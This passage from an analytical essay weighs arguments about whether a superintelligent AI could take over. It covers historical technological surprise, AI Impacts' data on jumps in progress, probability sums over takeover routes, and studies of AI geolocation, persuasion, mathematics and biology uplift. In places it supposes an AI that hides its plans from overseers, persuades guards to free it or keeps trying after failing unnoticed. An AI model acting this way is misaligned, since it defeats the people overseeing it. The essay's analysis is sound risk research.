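When people treat the rule's worst case as a prediction, they invite the charge that they see intelligence as magic. "Assume that it can get out of any box" is good advice for someone building a box, but in an argument that humanity will lose, it assumes what the capability premise has to establish. Sotala writes that with a superintelligence "we can assume that the AGI may get basically omnipotent". He calls this a simplifying assumption and drops it when he turns to weaker systems, but a critic who read only that sentence could reasonably think he saw intelligence as magic.

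## Does past technological surprise justify expecting unforeseen powers?

Many people who forecast an AI takeover point out that new technology has repeatedly surprised everyone. They therefore expect a superintelligence to have means that nobody has thought of yet. Because these are unknown unknowns, nobody can list them or give each a probability.

### Helicopters and starships

In one version of this argument, a chimpanzee in a tree can't foresee arrows or helicopters. In another, published in Time magazine in 2023, Yudkowsky likened a conflict with a superhuman AI to the eleventh century trying to fight the twenty-first. He has also imagined sending the plans for an air conditioner back to the eleventh century. Even people who managed to build it would be surprised when cold air came out, because nobody then knew that a gas cools as it expands.

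The analogies to the eleventh century and to chimpanzees support different conclusions. People in the eleventh century, like King Arthur's court in Twain's novel, were intelligent enough but lacked later discoveries. The comparison therefore applies to a superintelligence only if it could make nine centuries' worth of discoveries in the time it had. A chimpanzee is limited by its brain, so it couldn't understand a helicopter even if someone tried to explain it.

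Astral Codex Ten also gives the sceptics' answer to the chimpanzee analogy. The step from chimpanzee to human may have been a gain that can happen only once. Humans can't build starships, but we can tell stories about them, and we'd expect someone much smarter to be able to build one. There may be no more inventions that are as inconceivable to us as helicopters are to chimpanzees, only "a lot of starships that might or might not get built".

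### What Leonardo would have recognised

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), describes two ways in which experts wrongly call something impossible. In a failure of nerve, they have the relevant facts but won't accept what those facts imply. The astronomer Simon Newcomb, for example, claimed to prove that people couldn't fly when the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print. In a failure of imagination, the vital facts are still undiscovered, and the experts don't allow for that possibility. Only failures of imagination are good evidence for powers that nobody has foreseen, because in failures of nerve somebody had already foreseen the invention.

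Clarke's example of a failure of imagination is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that we could never know what the stars are made of. Within half a century of his death, astronomers were finding out with the spectroscope, which splits starlight into its colours. Clarke excuses Comte, saying that no one could have imagined such an instrument. But Joseph von Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight by about 1814, and those lines reveal which elements are present. A cleverer reader of Fraunhofer's map might have realised this sooner, though chemists also had to heat the elements in a laboratory to learn which lines each one produces.

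Clarke drew up lists of expected and unexpected inventions, using what Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions*, calls a "perplex the ancient" test. Clarke thought that Archimedes, Leonardo and Benjamin Franklin would soon grasp how a car or a helicopter worked, but that a television, a radar set or a nuclear reactor would baffle them. People had imagined the helicopter, which stands for the inconceivable in the story of the chimpanzee, and Leonardo drew something like it. Clarke's expected list also includes teleportation and immortality, which are starships in Alexander's sense, since people can easily imagine them but have never achieved them.

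As Kelly points out, Clarke had no data. Clarke didn't look for the earliest mention of each invention, and whether Archimedes would understand a machine is a different question from whether anyone predicted it. Kelly guesses that the most unexpected inventions rely on forces we can't see, whereas almost nothing a pill could do would surprise us. If he is right, the usual takeover scenarios are not very strange. Anyone who has had influenza can imagine an engineered disease, and bribery was already familiar in Archimedes' time.

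### Moonshine

Atomic energy is the favourite example of something wrongly declared impossible. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in London and soon thought of a way to do it. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more. After 80 doublings, a single neutron would cause about 10²⁴ reactions, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

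Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 but didn't know which element would work. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the crucial reaction in uranium at the end of 1938, and a team in Chicago started the first controlled chain reaction in 1942, five years after Rutherford's death.

Clarke writes that no scientist could have predicted the atomic bomb. Szilard is at least a partial counterexample, because he had worked out the chain reaction five years before anyone found a material that would sustain one. The story still gives us a good reason to distrust even the greatest experts when they call something impossible. But it doesn't show that the bomb was beyond human imagination in 1933, since Szilard imagined the main step that year. The idea also didn't give him much power, because the first bomb came twelve years later, after a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 money.

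### Counting the jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) uses measurements instead of anecdotes. The team collected suggested cases of abrupt progress, chose a metric for each, and compared every new record with the trend before it. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new machine that reaches 800 delivers 100 years of progress in five, so it arrives 95 years early. The team counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of 100 years or more "large." It called a jump "robust" if it judged the earlier trend regular enough to make the new record a clear departure.

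The team examined 38 trends and found jumps of at least ten years in 20 of them. It counted 88 such jumps, which 63 events had caused. Only ten events caused a jump that was both large and robust, and these affected 12 of the trends, or 32 per cent. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes all ten, including these six:

| Event | What it improved | Size of jump, in years of earlier progress | What lay behind it |
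|---|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | About 2,100 | A cable long enough for a technology already in use on land |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 | One engineer's wish to build a giant |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height a man-made object reached | About 230 | A weapon meant to frighten Parisians |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 | A new source of energy |
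| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets with enough range |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Temperature at which a material loses all electrical resistance | 140 | A new class of materials |

Most of these were larger or faster versions of something familiar. Grace thinks that people who watched the trends could have predicted the jump in missile speed, because a rocket has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all. Even the telegraph was less impressive than a 2,100-year jump sounds. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a letter of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

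The superconductor is better evidence for unforeseen powers. Physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees Celsius above absolute zero), but thirty years later the new ceramic superconducted at more than 90. Grace notes that this discovery and nuclear weapons both came with a major change in basic science.

AI Impacts' study measures abrupt progress, which is slightly different from the unforeseen progress that the chimpanzee argument needs. An invention can be abrupt without being unforeseen, or the reverse. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin by accident, for example, but AI Impacts found that it caused no jump of even ten years in American deaths from syphilis. The team also chose trends that it thought likely to contain jumps, and treats its figures as a loose upper bound for technology in general. The LessWrong post *a prior for technological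 discontinuities* lists big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If only a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, as its author assumes, the share falls to 8 per cent.

### Theories nobody had thought of

The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford has developed this kind of induction for scientific theories, and he explains it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. In the past, scientists accepted the best theory they had thought of. Later scientists then came up with radically different theories that the old evidence supported just as well. This happened as mechanics passed from Aristotle to Descartes, then to Newton and to modern physics, and Stanford thinks it has happened in virtually every field. He concludes that today's theories probably also have good alternatives that nobody has conceived.

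Stanford takes care to show that earlier scientists failed to think of the alternatives, rather than considering and dismissing them, so his cases are failures of imagination in Clarke's sense. He also admits that history can provide only fallible evidence.

Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, accepts that scientists miss alternatives to their theories but argues that parts of those theories survive, most likely the parts that let people manipulate things in detailed and systematic ways. For example, physicists from Thomson to Bohr had very different theories of the electron, but all believed in its negative charge. Chakravartty calls Stanford's problem a red herring in the debate about whether to believe scientific theories. Magnus (2009) defends it as a deep insight, though he thinks it should make us doubt only some theories.

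If Chakravartty is right, we have little reason to expect that a superintelligence would get round a physical limit that engineers rely on every day. A new theory can also add limits. Under Newton's mechanics, a rocket with enough fuel could reach any speed, but Einstein's theory of relativity keeps it below the speed of light. Theories nobody has thought of yet are a better reason for caution in fields where people can't yet manipulate things as reliably, such as the biology of the brain.

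Another reply to Stanford is useful outside philosophy. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, asks when a failure to find something is good evidence that it doesn't exist, and derives this formula:

chance that none exists, if nobody has found one = 1 ÷ (1 + (1 − s) × (1/p − 1))

Here p is the chance that none exists before we consider the search, and s is the chance that the search would have found one if it did. In Dellsén's example, p is 0.2 and s is 0.9, so after an unsuccessful search the chance that none exists rises from 20 to 71 per cent. With a poor search, where s is 0.1, it rises to only 22 per cent.

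We can apply this to ways an AI might seize power. Dellsén expects s to be higher when many skilled people have searched for a long time and are willing to consider rivals to the accepted view, and lower when the subject is hard to think about. Cryptographers have spent decades attacking the most widely used ciphers, so their failure to break them is strong evidence that the ciphers are secure. Far fewer people have looked for ways an AI in a data centre could gain world power. If no human could conceive of a particular way, s is zero, and our failure to find it is no evidence that it doesn't exist. The conclusion then depends entirely on p, and a history of human inventions is poor evidence for how many inventions humans could never think of.

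### Twenty routes at 5 per cent

Unlisted routes matter because small chances add up. Suppose an AI has twenty independent ways to take over, each with a 5 per cent chance of working. The chance that all of them fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one works is about 64 per cent. Someone who correctly judged each route unlikely to work could therefore be wrong to feel safe. If there are another twenty independent routes that nobody has thought of, each also with a 5 per cent chance, the chance that at least one works rises to about 87 per cent.

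But the routes may share an obstacle. Perhaps every one of them requires the AI to hide its plans from people who can read its reasoning, or to keep power stations running without human help. If there is an even chance that a single obstacle blocks all twenty routes, the chance that at least one works falls from 64 to 32 per cent. Adding more routes that face the same obstacle could never raise that chance above 50 per cent, because there would still be an even chance that all of them are blocked.

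Halving the total is right only if the 5 per cent estimates left out the obstacle. If they already included it, each route must have a 10 per cent chance when the obstacle is absent, and the chance that at least one works is about 44 per cent. That is still well below 64 per cent, even though each route is as likely to work as before. The total is lower because routes with a shared weakness tend to fail together, so they make up for one another less often than independent routes do.

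The AI's chance of success also depends on how many routes it can try. The 64 per cent is the chance that at least one route would work, which helps the AI only if it can find that route. If it chooses at random and is switched off after its first failure, its chance is 5 per cent. A good planner would do better than choosing at random, and an AI that could fail unnoticed could keep trying.

### The surprises that never came

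The historical examples are a biased sample, because people remember the supposedly impossible things that happened. Suppose experts had called a thousand things impossible and twenty of them happened anyway. A book about those twenty would make the experts look foolish, though they had been right 98 per cent of the time. Clarke's First Law holds that when a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something impossible, "he is very probably wrong". Clarke gives good examples but doesn't count the times such scientists were right. Some judgments of impossibility have held up. In 1775, for example, the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual-motion machines, and no one has built a working one since.

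Many successful inventions also took decades and a great many people. According to Clarke, Charles Babbage had worked out the principles of an automatic calculating machine by 1819 and spent the rest of his life trying to build one, with £17,000 of government money. Nobody could make the cogs precisely enough, and such machines became practical only with the electronics of the 1940s. A superintelligence might have Babbage's idea in a second and still need the machine tools. GPS is a more recent example. Brooks recalls in MIT Technology Review that the American armed forces started it in 1978 to deliver bombs accurately and first used it for that in 1991. Nobody at the start imagined that it would help farmers choose seeds for each part of a field, a use that emerged only after years of ordinary work.

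Other inventions didn't surprise everyone, because somebody had foreseen them from known physics. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued in 1903 that rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. He had derived an equation for their motion:

gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass at the start ÷ mass at the end)

Tsiolkovsky could tell which kind of fuel a rocket should use to escape the Earth long before anyone could build one. The rocket must reach about 11.2 kilometres a second. Burning hydrogen and oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres a second. If we ignore air resistance and the pull of gravity on the way up, the rocket must weigh about 12 tonnes at the start for every tonne that escapes. With gunpowder, whose exhaust leaves at roughly 1 kilometre a second, it must weigh more than 70,000 tonnes.

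About 19 years before it happened, Clarke proposed relaying radio and telephone signals around the world through three satellites that stay above fixed points on the equator. His success counts against his own claim that "the real future is not logically foreseeable". Epoch AI uses Clarke's and Tsiolkovsky's predictions to argue for working out now what future technologies would require, but it admits that it picked successes and that the failed attempts might make a gloomier list. Looking only at successes like Tsiolkovsky's would be as misleading as looking only at Rutherford's failure.

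History also contains unforeseen obstacles. The size of the Royal Navy's largest ships grew at an increasing rate until, as Grace notes, a simple extrapolation of the curve would have predicted infinitely large ships by the late 1860s. Instead, nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and was too big for the usual methods of repair.

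Some defences were unforeseen too. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin warned that "the bomber will always get through". Three years later British researchers showed that radio waves could detect an approaching aircraft, and by 1940 radar was helping fighter pilots to find German bombers. Radar is one of Clarke's own examples of a machine that would have baffled the ancients. Anyone who allows for an AI having unknown weapons therefore has to allow for people having unknown defences. A superintelligence might be better at discovering both, but people would start with far more laboratories.

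### From history to a probability

Unlisted routes deserve some weight, since physicists were wrong about superconductors and Rutherford was wrong about the atom. A forecaster who estimates a 20 per cent chance from all the routes she can think of should usually raise that figure, unless she has already allowed for routes she may have missed or for a shared obstacle that would stop those too.

She can't work out from the examples how much higher her total should be. If she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that some independent unlisted route would work, her total becomes 1 − 0.8 × 0.95, or 24 per cent. At 50 per cent, it becomes 60 per cent. Two people could accept all the facts about Comte, Szilard and the *Great Eastern* and still disagree by that much.

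In AI Impacts' study, each trend had a large and robust jump about once in a thousand years on average. If AI packed a century of ordinary progress into a decade, a typical trend from that sample would have roughly a 10 per cent chance of such a jump in that decade. But the jump might be in something irrelevant to conflict, such as the length of bridges, and even a new explosive would help an AI only if it could make and use the explosive before people stopped it. To estimate the chance of takeover from this rate, the forecaster would have to know how many trends matter in a conflict and how often a jump in one of them favours the attacker.

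## What do feats that looked impossible show?

Defenders of the capability premise also argue from feats that somebody has already performed. In *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low*, a LessWrong post from 2025, Expertium answers a blog commenter who thought that a superintelligent AI couldn't do anything too weird. Expertium replies that some people already do things that look like magic, and gives five examples:

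- Trevor Rainbolt plays GeoGuessr, a game in which players see a Google Street View scene and guess where it is. In one video he correctly places a photograph of nothing but blue sky in Indonesia.
- Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran a drug empire from prison.
- Stephen Wiltshire, an artist, drew New York on a sheet nineteen feet long after twenty minutes in a helicopter.
- Magnus Carlsen has played ten games of chess at once while blindfolded.
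- Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator, persuaded two armed bank robbers to surrender, using only a phone.

Expertium thinks that Guzmán and Voss matter most for controlling AI, since a confined machine might also use other people to get its way.

Commenters found problems with nearly all of these examples. The Rainbolt video is a selection of his best moments, and in one clip he admits he was basically lucky. Strong chess players already picture positions many moves ahead, so playing blindfolded adds less difficulty than it seems to. Guzmán's brother ran the business while he was in prison, and associates brought suitcases of cash for bribes. Robbers surrounded by police often have good reason to surrender, so Voss may have talked them into doing what was best for them anyway.

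One commenter offered a better prison example, the Russian revolutionary Sergey Nechayev. He won over his guards by talking to them and used them to contact a terrorist group outside. But he never got out, and died in prison in 1882.

Cole Wyeth objected that each example is a single skill developed through long experience, and that most such skills bring little power. Anyone with a camera can match Wiltshire, and anyone with a chess engine can beat Carlsen, but neither would become "god emperor". Another commenter, Viliam, replied that one mind with all these skills at once, running in as many copies as the hardware allowed, would be completely different. They thought we must either name a human ability that AI can never achieve or accept that AI can become enormously powerful. A third possibility is that an AI could match every human ability and still lack the money and associates that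 Guzmán had.

The commenter Bunthut pointed out that Wiltshire's drawing amazes us because a human brain produced it. Nobody is amazed that a computer can store a picture. The examples therefore don't show that people are too quick to call something magic when they talk about machines. Showing that would require a feat that astonished people even though a machine performed it.

### Photographs of rocks and grass

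In spring 2025 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that o3, an OpenAI model, had identified the exact spot in California where she had photographed a beach. Some readers suspected that it had used hidden location data or information about where she lived. Scott Alexander tested o3 for Astral Codex Ten, using one picture from Street View and old photographs of his own that had never been online. He pasted screenshots of the pictures into a paint program to remove any hidden data, and flipped them horizontally to make them harder to match with Street View.

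Alexander used Piper's long prompt, which she said improved the results considerably. The prompt instructed o3 to list what was visible before interpreting anything, then to consider plants, landforms, buildings and shadows separately. It also required o3 to name five candidate regions and try to disprove the most likely one before answering.

| Picture | Where it was | o3's first guess |
|---|---|---|
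| A flat, featureless plain | Texas–New Mexico border | The right region, about 110 miles off |
| Rocks and the flag of an invented country | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Within 8 km of Gorak Shep, which was right |
| A student's room | Sonoma State University, California | Ohio State University |
| Blades of grass | Westland, Michigan | The Pacific Northwest |
| Brown river water | The Mekong in Thailand | The Ganges (the Mekong came fourth) |
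| A suburban house | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

Alexander at first felt like the chimpanzee who sees a helicopter. The results calmed him slightly, because o3 seemed to use clues that people can understand, such as vegetation, rock type and the colour of the sky. It failed when a picture contained too few of them. He concluded that o3 was "just very, very smart", but he wondered whether any feat looks like simple pattern-matching once somebody has seen it done.

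His readers ran their own tests, which he collected in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*. The most thorough test used ten photographs. o3 came within about 3 km on four and missed the other six by 230 to 10,500 km. It did best at tourist spots, which fits Alexander's results, since far more people photograph the trail to Everest than a lawn in Michigan. He then tried close-ups of rocks on two other mountains, and o3 recognised Mount Fuji but not Mount Olympus.

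Much of the skill may therefore come from having seen a huge number of photographs. One reader, Daniel Kang, suspected that OpenAI had also trained o3 on this specific task, because the answers are easy to check and examples are plentiful. Alexander found this plausible but pointed to a benchmark on which models with less of that kind of training did almost as well. Either explanation makes the feat less mysterious without giving any reason to expect the same ability where examples are scarce or nobody can check the answers.

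Willison (2025) describes a five-picture match in which o3 narrowly beat Sam Patterson, a strong GeoGuessr player, even when Patterson planted false location data in the files. Alexander thought those pictures too easy to prove much. *GeoAgent* (2026) reports that leading models do better than non-experts, but it compared them with only six volunteers, whose average errors ranged from 1,720 to 3,751 km. According to *GeoRC* (2026), it is still unclear whether machines or human experts locate photographs more accurately, but the experts are much better at explaining their guesses.

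Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, gave 23 models 42 rounds from the finals of the GeoGuessr world championship. The models could turn, zoom and move along the street, but had no internet access. The scoring rule, as players have worked it out, is:

score = 5,000 × e^(−10 × distance in km ÷ 14,917)

A guess 1,000 km off still earns about 2,560 points. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352, which corresponds to an error of 207 km. The better of the two finalists' guesses in each round averaged 4,770, or 70 km. Each side had some advantages. The models had up to 40 steps while the players had only a minute, but the players could click on a map while the models had to state coordinates. Taking the better of two human guesses also raises the human average.

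So a feat that looked like magic turned out to be within human ability. Most of us had never seen how good a person can get at it, which supports Expertium's point that our sense of the impossible is unreliable. But the championship players already score 95 per cent of the maximum, so a machine can't score much higher, and GeoGuessr can tell us very little about what lies far above human ability.

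Mao and colleagues also found that models with extensive knowledge could still fail to use it. Across all the models, 46 per cent of championship attempts scored zero, mostly because the model ran out of steps or gave no guess, though any guess would have scored above zero. When the task was to find, read or count objects that weren't visible from the starting point, the best score was 35 per cent. GPT-5.4 came third on one set of locations but tied for eighteenth at finding objects.

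### Out-talking the professionals

Persuasion matters more to the capability premise than geography does, because a machine without hands needs people to act for it. Critics have often treated the idea of an AI that can change people's minds as a fantasy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested it in nearly 19,000 conversations. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's side, compared with people who had chatted about something neutral.

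| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. In their coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people in the first two studies was clearly more persuasive than the AI. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

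The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It replied within a second and averaged 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at the debaters' pace and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and 12 with them. People were bad at telling which claims were false, and false claims seemed to persuade them about as well as true ones.

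This is good evidence that the best human persuaders have not reached the limit of persuasion. It is weaker evidence that an AI could talk a guard into letting it out. Shifting a stranger's view of a policy by 14 points is a much smaller feat than getting someone to break the rules of their job. The effect also faded from about 13 points to 2 after five to ten months, though by then the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The extra donations had no measurable effect after four and a half months. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that great persuasive skill "does not imply limitless reach", since a persuader first needs access to people who are willing to talk.

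### From 5 per cent to nearly all of it

The steepest rise has been in mathematics. The FrontierMath Tier 4 benchmark began with 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The best score was about 5 per cent in July 2025. It rose to 13 per cent with GPT-5 Pro (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), then to 31 per cent (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*) and 38 per cent (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, by henry (2026) for the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

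Changes to the problems account for little of the rise. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) corrected twelve of them and removed seven. Even if all nineteen had been impossible to answer correctly before, a score of 5 per cent on the original 50 would have been about 8 per cent on the other 31. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems used for scoring, but this doesn't seem to have given GPT-5.4 Pro an unfair advantage. The model solved 25 per cent of the problems that OpenAI had seen and 55 per cent of those it hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

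Astra has also solved problems whose answers nobody knew. Zvi quotes OpenAI's list of them in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, and it includes new limits on how densely spheres can be packed. Finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computing at an earlier model's prices. An OpenAI researcher added that the company had tried other major problems without success, so the list, like Rainbolt's video, includes only the successes.

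A fixed list of problems avoids this. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AIs on 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, allowing each AI $300 per problem. Astra solved two, or 3 per cent. That figure has the opposite bias, because the list leaves out every Erdős problem that people or machines had already solved by August 2026. Solving even two such problems is remarkable, but a model with nearly full marks on one hard test can still fail almost completely on a harder one.

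### When the ability doesn't get through

Other studies measured what people achieved with AI, and found much smaller gains than the models' test scores suggested. By mid-2025 leading models outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to learn the steps involved in producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models of the time, without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Specialists and skilled forecasters had expected 27 and 12 per cent.

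The models' mistakes may explain this result. In the participants' chat records, the models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong, and beginners may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. People with AI got further through most of the steps, and 69 per cent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4 (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). The result counts against a dramatic effect in mid-2025,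 but doesn't show that AI had no effect.

Software has the advantage of being made entirely on a computer. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers as they adopted AI tools, and compared them with similar developers a year earlier. Those who had adopted every generation of tool produced about 17 times as many lines of code. They also recorded 180 per cent more commits (saved bundles of changes) and contributed to 50 per cent more projects, but released only 30 per cent more finished versions. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces the economists examined, but total use of new apps didn't rise in any of them.

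Demirer and colleagues think that the gains shrink because people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate how well AI output can substitute for human effort, on a scale where 0 means not at all, and get a low figure of 0.25. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weight on code and human review, is:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

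The exponent is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. If code and review both start at 1, output is 1. If AI doubles the code and people review no more than before, output rises to 1.21. Even unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. If code and review both grow tenfold, so does output. These figures illustrate Amodei's point about an air force that has more pilots than planes.

### Reading the two kinds of result together

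Measuring the returns to intelligence requires varying cognitive ability alone, which hardly any of these studies did. The persuasive AI was faster than the debaters, and its advantage disappeared when it lost that extra speed. The biology trial gave people a better adviser but didn't change their manual skill or judgment. The software study comes closest, because it compares successive generations of tools. Autocomplete, the earliest, raised commits by about 40 per cent and releases by 10 per cent. Adding two kinds of coding agent brought those increases to 180 and 30 per cent. But the later tools also had more freedom to act, so ability wasn't the only thing that changed.

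Even so, the pattern suggests that intelligence helps a lot when a task is almost entirely thinking, and little when something else is in short supply. A mathematician needs little besides ideas, and a computer can check a proof. A virologist also needs steady hands and working cells, and a software company needs customers. An AI takeover would involve both kinds of work, and critics and defenders of the risk arguments disagree about how much of each.

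A critic who extrapolates from the disappointing results has to assume that the bottleneck will stay. In the simplified model, the ceiling of 1.26 exists only because people do the reviewing, and a machine that could review code reliably would remove it. A machine with good robots or expert accomplices wouldn't depend on beginners in the laboratory. The score of 5 per cent on Tier 4 in July 2025 had proved to be far from a lasting limit fourteen months later.

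Defenders face a similar problem with the successes. Once a model has solved every problem in a test, the test can't measure further improvement, so it doesn't show how much more a superintelligence could do. Nobody in these studies tried to stop the machine, either. There is no opponent when a model works on an unsolved conjecture, and Hackenburg and colleagues' participants had no reason to be on their guard, whereas a prison officer who knew the AI's goal could refuse to talk to it.

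Researchers could measure the returns more directly by repeating the biology trial with each new generation of models, using the same tasks and similar beginners. A steep rise in the success rate would count against the critics' claim that thinking does little without practical skill, and no change would support it. But the trial would still only measure how much a model can help a beginner, which may be very different from what the model could do with its own laboratory.

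## Are the risk arguments unfalsifiable?

Repeating the biology trial would settle little if the people who fear superintelligence had an answer ready for every result. Many critics think they do, and call the risk arguments unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would count against them. In practice they use the word for four different faults:

1. No observation could ever count against the claim. Someone might say that a superintelligence would win by means beyond our understanding, and treat any apparent failure as part of its plan.
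2. No observation could count against the claim before the disaster. A superintelligence that tried to overpower humanity and failed would be strong evidence against the capability premise, but nobody wants to run that test.
3. The people who hold the claim explain every result afterwards. That is a fault in them, and somebody more careful might still test the claim.
4. The claim makes no predictions about earlier, weaker systems. It could still be open to other evidence, such as a calculation showing that one of its steps is physically impossible.

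An astronomer's prediction that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 2040 has none of these faults, because it implies where the asteroid will be next month, and anyone with a good telescope can check.

### What counts as a test

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a claim is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" meets this criterion because we could observe a black swan. No observation could contradict "There is a black swan somewhere", because however many white swans we find, there may be a black one we haven't seen. Yet the second claim is true and the first is false. We can therefore use Popper's criterion to identify claims we can test by trying to refute them, but not to decide which claims to believe.

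The criterion is also too strict for claims about probability. A forecast of a 60 per cent chance of rain is compatible with a dry day and a wet one. Bayesian reasoning handles such cases by asking how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

Suppose a forecaster gives the capability premise a 50 per cent chance of being true. She thinks the next generation of AI models has a 90 per cent chance of being better than the last at breaking into well-defended computer networks if the premise is true, and a 60 per cent chance if it is false. If the models do improve, she should raise her confidence in the premise to 60 per cent. If they don't, she should lower it to 20 per cent. If she had given the improvement the same probability in both cases, neither result could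 have changed her confidence.

If a result makes someone more confident in a claim, the opposite result should make them less confident. Anyone who says that AI's recent progress has made them more worried therefore implies that a lack of progress would have made them less worried.

The formula also implies that if pessimists and optimists assign the same probability to everything we might see before a disaster, that evidence can't favour either side. The lack of a test wouldn't then be a reason to think that the pessimists are wrong.

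### Three accusers

In his essay for MIT Technology Review, Brooks concludes from his story about Newton and the iPhone that once a technology looks like magic, "anything one says about it is no longer falsifiable". He calls such arguments faith-based. He is right that a claim with no stated limits can't be refuted, but our ignorance of the limits may be temporary. Newton could have found out that the phone needed charging by using it for a day. Similarly, we can learn about the limits of AI by testing each new system, provided that the claims about superintelligence are somehow connected to what those systems do.

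Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in technology companies, makes this complaint in *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*). He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how we would know that we were getting into a danger zone. He says that almost the only answer he gets is that he can't prove disaster won't happen, which is a poor answer. His question about the danger zone is the most useful of the three, because answering it would mean naming warning signs that people could look for in advance.

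Barnett and colleagues, who run the company Mechanize, give the longest version of the unfalsifiability objection. They ask for a theory with some evidence behind it, though they say it would be unreasonable to demand proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences. They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares neither foresaw today's language models nor expected such capable systems to be so easy to make friendly, yet have always said afterwards that their views fit the evidence. Barnett and colleagues compare this method to theology because it relies on long chains of reasoning about ideal, enormously powerful beings that nobody has observed.

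Mechanize builds simulated workplaces in which AI systems learn to do people's jobs, so it would lose business if the public accepted the case for stopping. The essay opens by acknowledging that critics think the company's work will destroy the world. Yudkowsky and Soares's institute raises money from people who fear AI. These interests are a reason to check the arguments carefully, but they don't reliably predict which side someone takes. For example, Andreessen and Point Nine both invest in AI companies, yet Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* is a rejoinder to Andreessen.

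### Motives and powers

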